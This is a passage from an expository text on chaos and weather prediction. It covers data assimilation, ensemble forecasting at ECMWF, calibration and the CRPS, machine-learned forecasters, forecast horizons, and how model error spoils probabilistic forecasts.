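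The result still depends on B, the estimate of the background's errors. For years ECMWF used long-term statistics, which gave similar error estimates in calm weather and near a developing cyclone. It now runs several 4D-Var analyses in parallel, with small random changes to the observations and the model, and estimates the background's error from the differences among them. Where the analyses disagree, σ_b is large, and the observations get more weight. In ECMWF's example of Tropical Cyclone Aere, near the Philippines in May 2011, the new error estimates allowed readings from land stations to correct the pressure over the sea to the north-east, which improved the estimate of the storm's position.

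### The ensemble Kalman filter

The *ensemble Kalman filter* estimates B from a set of short forecasts that start from slightly different states. Suppose five such forecasts put the airport at 13, 13, 15, 17 and 17 °C. Their average is 15 and their variance is 4, the two background figures in the worked example. The same five forecasts also give the covariance between the airport and the bay, which is positive if the forecasts that are warm at the airport tend to be warm over the bay too. The filter then applies the Kalman formula, adjusts the forecasts to match the new average and spread, and runs them forward to the next observations.

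Estimating B from a small set of forecasts avoids both the adjoint and the enormous matrix, but the estimate is rough. With 50 forecasts, two unrelated places will typically show a chance correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. If these correlations were left in, a temperature reading in Dublin would change the estimated wind over Peru. The usual remedy, *localisation*, suppresses correlations between distant places, including any that are real.

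*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains that the set also generally needs enough members to cover every direction in state space in which errors grow or persist, which means one for each non-negative Lyapunov exponent. If it has fewer, some growing errors never appear in the spread, and the filter's estimate can drift away from the real system while its estimated error remains small.

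ECMWF reports that 4D-Var still has more skill than any other method it has tested under realistic conditions. But ensemble methods are easier to divide among many processors, and it is unclear whether 4D-Var will be computationally feasible at a grid spacing of about a kilometre.

Better use of observations has contributed a good deal to recent progress in forecasting. ECMWF compared its daily forecasts with forecasts from ERA5, a *reanalysis* (a gridded reconstruction of past weather) that uses the same model and assimilation system for every year. Between 2002 and 2022, the lead time at which the daily forecasts fell below an anomaly correlation of 0.85 rose from 5 days to 6.3. For ERA5 it rose from 5.5 days to 5.9. Only the observations improved in ERA5, so they account for roughly 0.4 of the 1.3 days gained by the daily forecasts. The remaining 0.9 came from improvements in the model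 and the assimilation system, whose separate contributions can't be determined from this comparison.

### States that no record can tell apart

Judd and Smith (2001), in *Indistinguishable states I*, showed that for typical chaotic systems no method of analysing the observations can identify the present state exactly, so the floor of 0.87 in the table is not a defect of the Kalman filter. Their result holds even when the forecaster has a perfect model of a deterministic system and observations of every variable stretching back into the infinite past, and the only flaw is a random error in each observation.

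Take the true present state and some rival state, and follow both backwards in time. If the two trajectories were ever far apart, observations from that period count heavily against the rival. If they become closer and closer the further back one looks, the older observations hardly distinguish them. For errors with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ, Judd and Smith's measure of how likely the two are to remain indistinguishable is

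Q = exp( −Σ d_t² / 4σ² )

where d_t is the distance between the trajectories at time t and the sum covers the whole past. Q is 1 for two identical states and falls to zero if the sum is infinite.

For the frictionless pendulum, two different trajectories stay about equally far apart forever. The sum grows without limit, so a long enough record always identifies the right one. In a chaotic system, there are nearby states whose distance doubles at each step going forwards and therefore halves at each step going backwards. If they are a distance d apart now, the sum is

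d² (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (4/3) d²

The sum is finite and gives Q = exp(−d²/3σ²), where d is the difference between the two states and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. Q is 0.72 when the states differ by one standard deviation and still 0.26 when they differ by two. The latest observation supplies three quarters of the sum and the latest three 98 per cent, so a century of older records would add almost nothing.

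The states still consistent with past observations differ in the directions where errors grow, which is the worst case for forecasting. States that differ in a direction where errors shrink were far apart in the past, so old observations easily distinguish them. Next week's observations would distinguish the remaining states, but too late to improve the forecast.

Judd and Smith calculated these sets of states for the Ikeda map, a two-variable model from laser physics. With a measurement error of 0.2, the sets formed thin curves along the attractor, and more than half of them folded back on themselves. In one set, the probability had two separate peaks. A filter that keeps only an average and a variance could not represent this shape. When they estimated the most likely state in one example, using more than about six past observations improved the estimate little, and its error levelled off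 at about half the measurement error. They argue that the most likely state has no special value for forecasting, since its future may be quite different from that of the true state. They recommend forecasting from a sample of the indistinguishable states.

Better instruments shrink the set of states consistent with the measurements. For small measurement errors, the set shrinks in proportion to their size, σ, and with no error it would usually contain a single state. Measuring fewer variables or using an imperfect model enlarges the set. *Indistinguishable States II* (2004) reports that ignoring even small model errors can systematically worsen the estimate of the state.

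### What happens when variables are left out

Another way to deal with unmeasured variables is to leave them out and look for a rule that involves only the measured ones. The *Mori–Zwanzig formalism*, which takes its name from the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig, shows what such a rule must contain. *Model Reduction with Memory and the Machine Learning of Dynamical Systems* (2018) introduces it with a linear system of two variables. Let x be the measured variable and y the hidden one:

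dx/dt = ax + by

dy/dt = cx − ky

Solving the second equation for y and putting the answer into the first gives

dx/dt = a x(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ks) x(t − s) ds + b e^(−kt) y(0)

The first term on the right depends only on the present value of x. The integral is a *memory* term. At each past time s, x influenced y, and what remains of that influence now acts back on x. The last term comes from the starting value of the hidden variable y. It follows an exact law, but someone who cannot measure y cannot tell it from a random disturbance, and physicists call it *noise*.

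Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026), in *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, apply the same procedure to a frictionless oscillator whose position is measured and whose velocity is hidden. For the pendulum, their result reads

dθ/dt = v(0) − ω² ∫₀ᵗ θ(t − s) ds

The present angle has no separate term because it doesn't indicate which way the bob is moving. The hidden starting velocity and the history of the angle together determine the motion.

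If k is positive, both the memory and the effect of the unknown starting value fade with time, so a forecaster needs only a short history. But if the hidden variables are themselves chaotic, their unknown starting values can continue to affect the measured variables.

*Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* emphasises that memory and noise are therefore direct consequences of the original equations. Averaging over the missing variables generally gives wrong results. *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017) adds that even a very small memory term can be necessary for an accurate simulation. This applies to weather models because even nine billion numbers leave out every gust and cloud much smaller than a nine-kilometre grid cell, and those affect the larger flow.

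The formalism is exact, but it still requires knowledge of the hidden variables. Wang and colleagues reproduced the motion of three oscillators in a chain of five without including the other two as variables, but their equation contained the dynamics and starting values of those two. In nonlinear systems, the memory term usually has no formula, so modellers have to approximate it.

### Rebuilding a state from one series

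If the past of a measured variable bears traces of the hidden ones, it may be possible to recover them. Two photographs of a pendulum a moment apart are enough to show which way it is moving. The Dutch mathematician Floris Takens turned this idea into a theorem in 1981. Take one measured quantity s and form a list of its present value and several earlier ones:

( s(t), s(t − τ), s(t − 2τ), …, s(t − (M − 1)τ) )

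Suppose the system is deterministic and has settled onto an attractor of dimension D. If M is greater than 2D, then for almost every smooth choice of s, different states on the attractor give different lists. The list can therefore serve as a state, and an exact rule takes each list to the next.

The factor of two prevents accidental crossings. A tangled curve drawn on paper usually crosses itself, which a trajectory cannot do. In three dimensions, a slight nudge separates the strands. A curve has dimension one, so three is the first whole number above twice its dimension. The attractor of Lorenz's convection model is a fractal with a dimension of about 2.06. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* describes a later extension by Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli that covers fractal attractors. Twice 2.06 is 4.12, so five values of X can replace X, Y and Z.

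The words "almost every" exclude some natural measurements. Lorenz's equations stay the same if X and Y both change sign and Z does not, so a record of Z alone, however long, cannot show which way the fluid is turning.

Takens's theorem also assumes measurements without noise, and here the pendulum shows how fragile the method can be. Two readings of the angle, a time τ apart, give the velocity as

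v(t) = ω (θ(t) cos ωτ − θ(t − τ)) / sin ωτ

With perfect readings, any short delay between them works. But if each reading has a typical error of 0.05 degrees, the velocity is wrong by about 0.16 degrees per second when the readings are half a second apart, and by about 7 degrees per second when they are a hundredth of a second apart. The first error is one per cent of the bob's top speed, and the second is nearly half of it.

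The theorem guarantees that the reconstruction preserves how the attractor is connected, but not the distances between states. Two very different states can therefore have nearly identical lists, and a little noise is enough to confuse them. Yap (2010), in *Stable Takens' Embeddings for Linear Dynamical Systems*, notes that small imperfections can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reconstruction. Yap also found that for some linear systems, lengthening the list stops helping beyond a certain point. In a chaotic system, very old values are of little use anyway, for the same reason that Judd and Smith's sum converges.

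High dimension creates a separate difficulty. The theorem guarantees that a rule exists but doesn't give it, so a forecaster has to learn the rule from examples. The simplest way is to search the record for an earlier moment that resembled the present and see what came next. Finding a match to within a tenth of the range in each of D dimensions takes roughly 10^D examples. That is a hundred examples for D = 2 but ten billion for D = 10, which would take more than a million years to collect at one reading an hour. The global atmosphere varies in far more than ten independent ways. Judd and Smith remark that the wait for a close match can exceed the lifetime of the system.

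### Forecasters trained on partial records

For systems with only a few variables, the examples are easy to collect, and researchers have trained many kinds of program on them. An influential early approach was *reservoir computing*, which Herbert Jaeger described in 2001. The measurements are fed into a large network with fixed random connections. The network retains traces of past inputs, which serve much the same purpose as Takens's list. Training adjusts only the final step, which computes a prediction from the state of the network. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a forecast of any length.

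More recent programs are trained in advance on other data. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested Chronos, a forecaster built on the architecture of a language model. Its developers had trained it on about a hundred billion observations of many kinds, but none from chaotic systems. Zhang and Gilpin gave it short records from 135 simulated chaotic systems of three to six variables, with 20 starting points for each system. Each record had 512 values, covering about 17 Lyapunov times. Chronos then forecast each variable for another ten Lyapunov times from that variable's record alone.

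On average, Chronos's forecasts stayed within the error limit for up to about one Lyapunov time. Its three largest versions did better than every model that Zhang and Gilpin had trained on the same records, except for a neural network named N-BEATS. In one example from Lorenz's equations, the forecast followed the true trajectory for more than three Lyapunov times, but forecasts from other starting points on the same attractor were much worse. The trained models' forecasts improved on every system when they received all the variables together, so hiding some of the variables had reduced their accuracy.

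Much of Chronos's success comes from copying. Its forecasts were better when the last stretch of the record closely resembled an earlier stretch, and it tended to repeat what had followed that earlier stretch. Like searching the record for a past match, this works because a system with a small attractor returns near an earlier state within a few Lyapunov times, which the atmosphere does not do.

A later test on the same 135 systems gave similar horizons. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) describes a forecaster that needs no training and works from a record of about three Lyapunov times. The forecaster's average horizon was a little over one Lyapunov time, longer than that of any trained model in the comparison.

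According to the horizon formula, a forecast that lasts one Lyapunov time behaves as if its initial error were e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, of the tolerable error. For three Lyapunov times the figure is 5 per cent. These errors are large for noise-free simulations, and they come from an imperfectly learned rule as well as from the hidden variables.

Some papers report much longer horizons. *Model discovery for dynamical systems with complex-valued product units* (2026) cites a reservoir computer that predicted the Lorenz system for more than 30 Lyapunov times. Over that time a small error grows by a factor of about ten trillion, so the starting state and the learned rule must both have been accurate to about thirteen decimal places, far more precise than any thermometer. *Position* (2026), a critique of current time-series models, notes that horizons of many Lyapunov times always come from noise-free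 simulations, and describes a horizon approaching one Lyapunov time as a good result. It adds that the figure depends heavily on the error limit, which each research team chooses. In *Watch your neighbors* (2026), adding noise to the training data shortened the horizon for all three training methods compared.

A method can sometimes learn a system's rule perfectly. The one in *Model discovery* searches for the system's equations, and it recovered those of three chaotic systems, including Lorenz's, exactly in 84 per cent of trials. In those trials the forecast never separated from the true trajectory, because both started from exactly the same coordinates, a precision no real measurement could supply.

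## What does a forecast gain by following many possible states at once?

Data assimilation narrows the present state to a range of possibilities, but a forecast that starts from the best estimate alone ignores the rest of that range. An *ensemble* forecast runs the model from many plausible states. The runs, called *members*, are a sample of what could happen. The aim is to predict how likely each outcome is, rather than a single trajectory.

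### From a trajectory to a distribution

The meteorologist Edward Epstein set out this aim in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969). He assumed that the atmosphere obeys deterministic laws and put all the uncertainty into the starting state. If p(x, t) is the probability density of state x at time t, and dx/dt = f(x) is the ordinary equation of motion, then

∂p/∂t + ∇·(p f) = 0

This equation moves probability through state space along the system's trajectories, much as a river carries dye. The total always stays at one.

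Under Lorenz's idealised rule, small differences in a number M double at every step. Suppose M is initially equally likely to be anywhere in an interval one millionth wide. The interval is about 0.001 wide after ten steps and 0.03 wide after fifteen, and after twenty it covers the whole range from 0 to 1. By then the forecast is the same as climatology. A single run started from the middle of the interval would still give one exact number at step twenty, with no indication that it was worthless as a forecast.

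For the atmosphere, nobody can solve the equation for p. Dividing the range of each of the nine billion numbers in ECMWF's state into just ten parts would give 10 to the power of nine billion boxes to keep track of. Epstein therefore calculated only the averages, variances and covariances of the variables, as Lewis (2014), in *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*, recounts. Lorenz's convection equations show what this involves. Averaging dZ/dt = XY − bZ over the distribution gives

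d⟨Z⟩/dt = ⟨X⟩⟨Y⟩ + cov(X, Y) − b⟨Z⟩

where the angle brackets mean averages. A single forecast from the average state leaves out the covariance term, so it gradually departs from the true average. The covariance has its own equation, which contains averages of three variables multiplied together, and the equations for those contain products of four. Epstein had to cut the series off somewhere. Even then, nine billion variables have about 4 × 10¹⁹ covariances.

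In 1974 Cecil Leith analysed a simpler alternative, the *Monte Carlo* method, which weather services now use. The forecaster draws some starting states at random, runs the ordinary model from each, and counts how often each outcome occurs. If the true probability of an outcome is q, the fraction of M runs that produce it has a typical error of √(q(1 − q)/M). With 50 runs and a probability of 30 per cent, that is 6.5 percentage points. This error doesn't depend on the number of variables, so sampling works as well for the atmosphere as for a pendulum, but halving the error takes four times as many runs.

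### How ECMWF builds its ensemble

ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) both began running ensembles routinely in 1992. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the version in use since 12 May 2026. Twice a day, ECMWF runs 51 forecasts to day 15 on its nine-kilometre grid. One, the *control*, starts from the best estimate of the present state, and the other 50 start from slightly altered states. Once a day it also runs 101 forecasts to day 46 on a coarser grid.

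Fifty members are too few to cover a state space with billions of dimensions, and most random changes to the starting state would miss the directions in which errors grow fastest. If the members then stayed close together, forecasters could not tell whether the weather was unusually predictable or the sample had missed those directions. ECMWF therefore chooses the changes deliberately, in two ways.

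ECMWF takes part of each change to the starting state from its ensemble of data assimilations, the parallel 4D-Var analyses that also supply its estimates of background error. The 50 analyses finish too late for direct use, so ECMWF takes six-hour forecasts from the previous set and shifts them to make their average match the latest analysis. Since May 2026 it has shifted only the large-scale features. ECMWF's *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* explains that leaving the small-scale features alone makes the starting states more realistic, particularly for tropical cyclones.

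These analyses alone have not yet given a reliable sample of the errors, so ECMWF adds changes built from *singular vectors*, the small disturbances that grow most over a fixed period. A system with two variables shows how they differ from the directions of long-term growth. Suppose that at each step an error (x, y) becomes

x → x + 3y, y → y/2

In one step, an error in x alone keeps its size, while an error of 1 in y alone becomes an error of 3 in x and 0.5 in y. The fastest-growing mixture, which is mostly y, grows by a factor of 3.2. No error in this system ever grows more than about sixfold, so the Lyapunov exponent is zero, and someone who looked only at the exponent would not expect errors to grow at all.

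ECMWF looks for the disturbances whose energy grows most in 48 hours, called singular vectors. It calculates 50 for each hemisphere outside the tropics and a few more around each tropical cyclone, and adds a different random combination of them to each ensemble member. The parallel analyses sample errors that have already grown, while the singular vectors sample errors likely to dominate the forecast from about day two.

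NCEP's original method, *breeding*, also finds errors that have grown in the recent past. The forecaster adds a small random disturbance to the analysis and runs the model with and without it for a few hours. The forecaster then scales the difference between the runs back down to the size of the original disturbance, adds it to the next analysis, and repeats the process. After a few days the fastest-growing errors dominate the difference, which is called a *bred vector*. ECMWF cites a test that compared small ensembles with a large random one in a simplified atmospheric model. Close agreement among the members of a small ensemble was a reliable sign of agreement in the large one when the members started from singular vectors, but a much less reliable sign when they started from local Lyapunov vectors, which are closely related to bred vectors.

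ECMWF also gives each member slightly different equations by randomly varying 27 uncertain elements in the formulas for processes such as convection, cloud and radiation.

### Using the spread

The fraction of members in which something happens is an estimate of its probability. Suppose 15 of 50 members have ice on the roads tomorrow morning. Gritting would cost the council £10,000, and ice on untreated roads would cause £50,000 of damage. Without gritting, the expected loss is 30 per cent of £50,000, or £15,000, so the council should grit even though most members stay above freezing. A single forecast of no ice would have led to the wrong choice. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of forecasts in general as choosing the action with the best expected result.

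The *spread*, meaning how far apart the members are, also shows how much confidence to place in each day's forecast. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in England passed 40 °C for the first time on record. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, ran a machine-learned ensemble for that day from conditions five days earlier. All 51 members predicted unusual heat in England and northern France, but its severity varied widely, from 4.1 to 12.1 degrees above normal, with an average of 7.7. The actual figure was 9.35.

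### Why the average beats a single member

Suppose the temperature three weeks from now is equally likely to be 4 degrees above normal or 4 degrees below, and the forecast no longer contains any information about which. A single ensemble member is right half the time and misses by 8 degrees the other half, so its average squared error is 32. The average of many members is close to normal, a temperature that never occurs in this example. It always misses by about 4 degrees, so its squared error is about 16, half that of a single member.

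A single ensemble member that has lost all skill has an RMSE √2 times that of a climatological forecast. Half of its mean squared error comes from its own departures from normal. Averaging M such members divides that half by M, which lowers the factor from √2 to √(1 + 1/M).

| Number of members averaged | RMSE compared with climatology |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
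| 50 | 1.01 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten members. In the first few days, averaging the members improves little on the control forecast, because the errors are still small enough to grow in proportion to their starting size. Opposite disturbances therefore largely cancel, and the average stays close to the control.

Averaging the members removes whatever differs between them. If ten members each contain a storm with a central pressure 30 hectopascals below its surroundings, but in ten different places, their average has ten shallow dips of 3 hectopascals and no strong winds anywhere, unlike any real weather map. *VistaCast* (Hou and Wang, 2026) explains that machine-learned models trained to minimise squared error blur even a single forecast in a similar way, because the average of the possible outcomes is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error.

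For the same reason, forecasters should calculate observables from each member before averaging. The power in the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed. If two members have winds of 5 and 15 metres per second, the cube of their average wind is 1,000, but the average of their cubes is 1,750.

### Calibration

An ensemble is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often events occur. Over all the days on which 30 per cent of members predict frost, frost should occur about 30 per cent of the time. One forecast can't show whether an ensemble is calibrated, since a 30 per cent chance is compatible with either outcome.

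A common test compares the spread with the error of the ensemble average. In a calibrated ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member. Its typical distance from the average of M members is then

spread = √( (M + 1)/M × s² )

where s² is the variance among the members. The factor (M + 1)/M allows for the sampling error in the average itself. Dividing the spread by the RMSE of the ensemble average gives the *spread–skill ratio*, which should be 1. A lower ratio means that the ensemble is overconfident.

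The five airport forecasts used to illustrate the ensemble Kalman filter, at 13, 13, 15, 17 and 17 °C, have a variance of 4, so their spread is √(6/5 × 4), or 2.19 degrees. If the ensemble has this spread on four days and its average misses by 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees, the RMSE is 2.74 degrees. The ratio of spread to RMSE is then 0.80, so the spread is a fifth too small. A real test would need hundreds of days and separate results for each region, because an ensemble that is too narrow in the tropics and too wide elsewhere can still have an overall ratio of 1.

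Cheon's ensemble has an average ratio of 0.99 over the first ten days. But calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, since climatology is calibrated too.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The standard score for a whole distribution is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the value will be x or less. After the event, the ideal forecast would have been a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value y. The CRPS is the squared gap between the two, added up over all values:

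CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x − y))² dx

where H is 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M, this is the same as

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the second sum covers all ordered pairs of members. The first term is the average miss, and the second gives credit for spread. The score is in the units of the forecast, and lower is better.

Suppose an ensemble has three members, at 14, 16 and 18 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 17 °C. The members' errors are 3, 1 and 1 degrees, so the average error is 1.67. The differences between members, counting each pair in both orders, add up to 16. Dividing by 18, which is twice the square of the number of members, gives 0.89. Subtracting this from the average error gives a CRPS of 0.78 degrees. The table compares this ensemble with two others that have the same average.

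| Members (°C) | Average miss | Credit for spread | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 16, 16 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 14, 16, 18 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 8, 16, 24 | 5.67 | 3.56 | 2.11 |

The score penalises a distribution for being too narrow or too broad. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) points out that it equals the absolute error for a single forecast. Single forecasts and ensembles can therefore be compared directly. The score is also *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe.

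However, the CRPS is calculated separately for each place and variable. Shuffling Dublin's temperatures among the members, while leaving Belfast's alone, would not change either city's score, even if some members then had a heatwave in one city and snow in the other. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes a machine-learned ensemble trained on this score, therefore also checks that individual members look like real weather.

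### How long ensembles beat climatology

Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, used the CRPS to measure how long ECMWF's ensemble remained better than climatology. They tested 107 forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each 32 days long. For the climatological baseline, they built a 100-member ensemble from the weather at the same time of year in the previous 20 years. They defined the horizon as the lead time at which the forecasts' average CRPS was no longer significantly lower than the baseline's, at the 99 per cent level.

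They summarise the forecast horizon for conditions at a particular place and moment as 16 to 23 days. The table gives some of the individual horizons in days, and its figures for the hemispheres exclude the tropics.

| Quantity | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere | Tropics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (about 5.5 km up) | 22 | 19 | – |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up | 23 | 16.5 | 22 |
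| West–east wind about 1.5 km up | 17 | 15.5 | 21.5 |
| Temperature about 12 km up | 28 | 19 | 19.5 |

The widely quoted 23 days is therefore the horizon for one variable in one hemisphere. It also depends on subtracting the model's average error, which Buizza and Leutbecher estimated from 500 forecasts for past years. Without this correction, the horizon fell to 19.5 days.

These horizons are much longer than the time the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's ensemble average now takes to fall to 0.6, which is about ten days. Most of the difference comes from the threshold, because Buizza and Leutbecher counted any detectable improvement on climatology, however small. They acknowledge that few users might be able to benefit from so little skill. With more forecasts, they could have detected even smaller improvements, which might have lengthened the horizons further.

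They also measured a horizon of 17 days for single forecasts of the 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere, compared with 22 days for the ensemble. In the southern hemisphere, the single forecast lasted 21.5 days and the ensemble 19. The longer horizon doesn't show that the single forecast was better, because its baseline was one randomly chosen past sequence of weather, which is much easier to beat than the full climatological distribution.

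More recent estimates for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble do not exceed these. *ChaosBench* (2024), a set of standard tests for forecasts several weeks ahead, found that the ensemble's CRPS was no better than climatology's after 15 to 20 days.

Machine-learned ensembles now have lower scores at most lead times up to day 15. *GenCast* (2023) reported a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The ensemble in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) did better on 560 of 570 combinations. Cheon's did better on 96 per cent, with a CRPS 8.3 per cent lower on average over the first ten days. A single graphics processor produced all 51 of its members in 69 seconds. Some of its early advantage came from starting with the ERA5 reanalysis, which was also the truth for scoring. Starting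 from ECMWF's operational analysis instead made its CRPS 9 to 14 per cent worse on day one, but less than 1.5 per cent worse after day ten.

ECMWF now runs a machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026) announced new versions of both for the same day in May. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), AIFS ENS had the best scores of the ensembles compared at every lead time, but by day 15 all of them had lost most of their advantage over climatology.

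Hou and Wang's machine-learned ensemble runs much further, to day 44, and they report that its CRPS matches that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The scores are not fully comparable, however. Hou and Wang's model predicts daily averages, which are easier to forecast than conditions at one moment. The ECMWF scores are for conditions at one moment and come from an old version of its model.

### Members need nearly the right dynamics

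An ensemble represents the uncertainty correctly only if its members change in nearly the same way as the real atmosphere. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between members, but it can't reduce an error that they all share. If the shared error is b, the squared error of the ensemble average is

s²(1 + 1/M) + b²

With a standard deviation of 2 degrees among the members and a shared error of 1.5, the RMSE stays at 2.5 degrees or more, however many members there are. The spread–skill ratio is about 0.8. A constant shared error is easy to subtract. Buizza and Leutbecher's correction extended the horizon for tropical temperatures at a height of about 1.5 kilometres from 12.5 days to 22. Errors that change with the weather are harder to remove.

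The model also has to make small differences grow in the right places. Outside the tropics, they grow fastest along the storm tracks, where contrasts between warm and cold air supply energy to developing storms. Cheon found that a network trained only on past weather had learned this pattern. Over three days, the spread in the 500 hPa height grew 4.2-fold near 50° north but only 1.5-fold at the equator. The map of this growth had a correlation of 0.91 with the theoretical growth rate of storms. In a model without this instability, the forecasts would stay close together while the real atmosphere moved away from all of them.

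## What happens when the equations are slightly wrong?

All the members of an ensemble run on the same equations, or nearly the same, so an error in those equations can push every member off course together. In a chaotic system that error also grows. Suppose that errors double at every step and that the equations add a new error of size m each time. A forecast that starts with an error δ then has, after n steps, an error of up to

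2ⁿδ + (2ⁿ − 1)m

Wrong equations therefore degrade the forecast about as much as an extra error of m in the starting state, but better measurements cannot remove their effect. If δ and m are the same size, eliminating the measurement error δ extends the forecast by only one step.

### Wrong parameters, wrong equations and small clouds

Sometimes the equations are right and only a parameter is wrong. In *Model error in weather forecasting*, Orrell, Smith and colleagues (2001) treated Lorenz's convection equations with the heating parameter r set to 28 as the real system, and the same equations with r = 28.1 as the model. They ran the model from 500 starting states within 0.01 of the true one. By the time the real system had covered about a tenth of one circuit of its attractor, every run was more than 0.01 away from it. With enough good data, a forecaster could find that r is 28 and correct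 the model.

A structural model error, such as the small-swing formula's error in the pendulum's period, can't be fixed that way. In *Model error in weather and climate forecasting*, Allen, Kettleborough and Stainforth likewise distinguish imperfections caused by incomplete observations or understanding from those that can't be eliminated because they are intrinsic to the model's structure.

Weather models have structural errors partly because of their grids. A grid cell nine kilometres wide has a single value for humidity at each level, while a cumulus cloud may be only one kilometre across. Suppose the average relative humidity in a cell is 80 per cent. If the humidity is uniform, the cell has no cloud. If half the cell is at 100 per cent and the other half at 60, half of it may be cloudy. The stored average is the same in both cases, but the clouds shade the ground, release heat and may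 produce rain.

Modellers therefore add formulas that estimate the combined effect of such small processes from each cell's average values, a method called *parametrisation*. At each time step, the model first calculates how the wind moves air between cells. The formulas then use the temperature, humidity and wind in each column of cells to estimate the heating, moistening and drag that clouds and turbulence would typically cause there.

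Orrell and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that Lorenz designed in 1996. Eight large-scale variables sit around a circle, like temperatures along a line of latitude, and each obeys

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) − xᵢ + 10 − Uᵢ

Here Uᵢ is the combined effect of four small, fast variables attached to xᵢ. A model without the small variables needs a substitute for 10 − Uᵢ. The simplest substitute is a constant, 9.62. A formula that depends on xᵢ keeps the model close to the full system for substantially longer. But even the best such formula is inexact, because the small variables can be in many different states for the same value of xᵢ.

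A *stochastic* parametrisation represents this remaining uncertainty with random numbers. The modeller can add a random amount to the formula's result or vary the formula's parameters at random, as ECMWF does in its ensemble. The random numbers have the same role as the noise term in the Mori–Zwanzig equation. Because each ensemble member gets different ones, the ensemble's spread includes some of the uncertainty about small processes, though the random numbers don't put any particular cloud in the right place. Orrell and colleagues caution that varying the parameters cannot make up for a formula of the wrong form.

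### The demon's apprentices

If every weather model has structural errors, it matters whether small errors can make its forecasts much worse. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that small structural errors can ruin even a forecast of probabilities. They imagine that Laplace's demon has two apprentices, who can both compute anything instantly but cannot measure the present exactly. The senior apprentice knows the true equations, while the freshman's are slightly wrong. The argument has six steps.

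1. Chaos ruins single forecasts but not probabilities. The senior apprentice can carry a distribution of possible starting states forward with the true equations, and the resulting probabilities are a sound basis for bets at every lead time.
2. Every real model has structural errors, so real forecasters are in the freshman's position.
3. Forecasters who rely on a model's probabilities assume that a model close to the truth gives probabilities close to the true ones. Frigg and colleagues call this the closeness-to-goodness link.
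4. The link fails in a simple example, a fish pond.
5. The failure is probably common. Only a property called structural stability would guarantee the link, and mathematicians have shown that systems with more than two dimensions often cannot be assumed to have it.
6. No remedy for wrong equations is as good as the ensemble is for wrong starting states. A forecaster could try to average over all possible models, but nobody knows how to define that set or how to assign a probability to each model in it.

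They conclude that anyone who bases decisions on a nonlinear model's probabilities has to argue first that the model is structurally stable.

### The fish pond

Let x be the density of fish in the pond, as a fraction of the most it can hold. The freshman predicts next week's density with the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x). The true rule is

x → (1 − ε) · 4x(1 − x) + ε · (16/5) · x(1 − 2x² + x³)

with ε = 0.1. The second rule looks quite different, but some algebra shows how close the two are. If z is the freshman's prediction for next week, the true value is z − 0.02z(1 − z). Since z(1 − z) is never more than a quarter, the freshman's prediction is never wrong by more than 0.005 after one week.

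Frigg and colleagues drew 1,024 possible starting densities, moved them forward under both rules, and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal intervals. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight, so by then the freshman gave almost no probability to the densities that were actually likely.

They repeated the calculation from 2,048 random starting points and measured the disagreement with the *relative entropy*,

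S = Σ p_F ln(p_F / p_T)

where p_F is the freshman's probability for an interval, p_T is the true one, and the sum covers all the intervals. S is zero when the two agree. A value of 7 means that the outcomes the freshman expects are typically about 1,100 times less likely than the freshman thinks. After eight weeks, almost half of the cases scored 7 or more, and the freshman's probabilities were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter.

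Smaller errors can be costly too. Suppose the freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead, when the two distributions still look alike. If he gives an outcome probability p, the casino pays £1/p for each pound staked on it when it occurs. If its true probability is q, gamblers get back an average of £q/p per pound staked. So if he gives a 2 per cent chance to an outcome whose true probability is 10 per cent, the casino pays out an average of £5 for every £1 staked on it.

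Nine gamblers each bet a tenth of their money in every round on outcomes to which the casino gave a probability within a certain range. They knew nothing that the casino didn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least ten times as much money as they started with. In the 2,048 repeats of the game, most casinos with a capital of £1 million went bankrupt after a few rounds, and the last one closed after 40 rounds. The casino became sustainable when the freshman set the odds as if no outcome had a probability below 20 per cent. Frigg and colleagues tentatively suggest shortening the odds in this way, although the probabilities they imply then add up to more than one.

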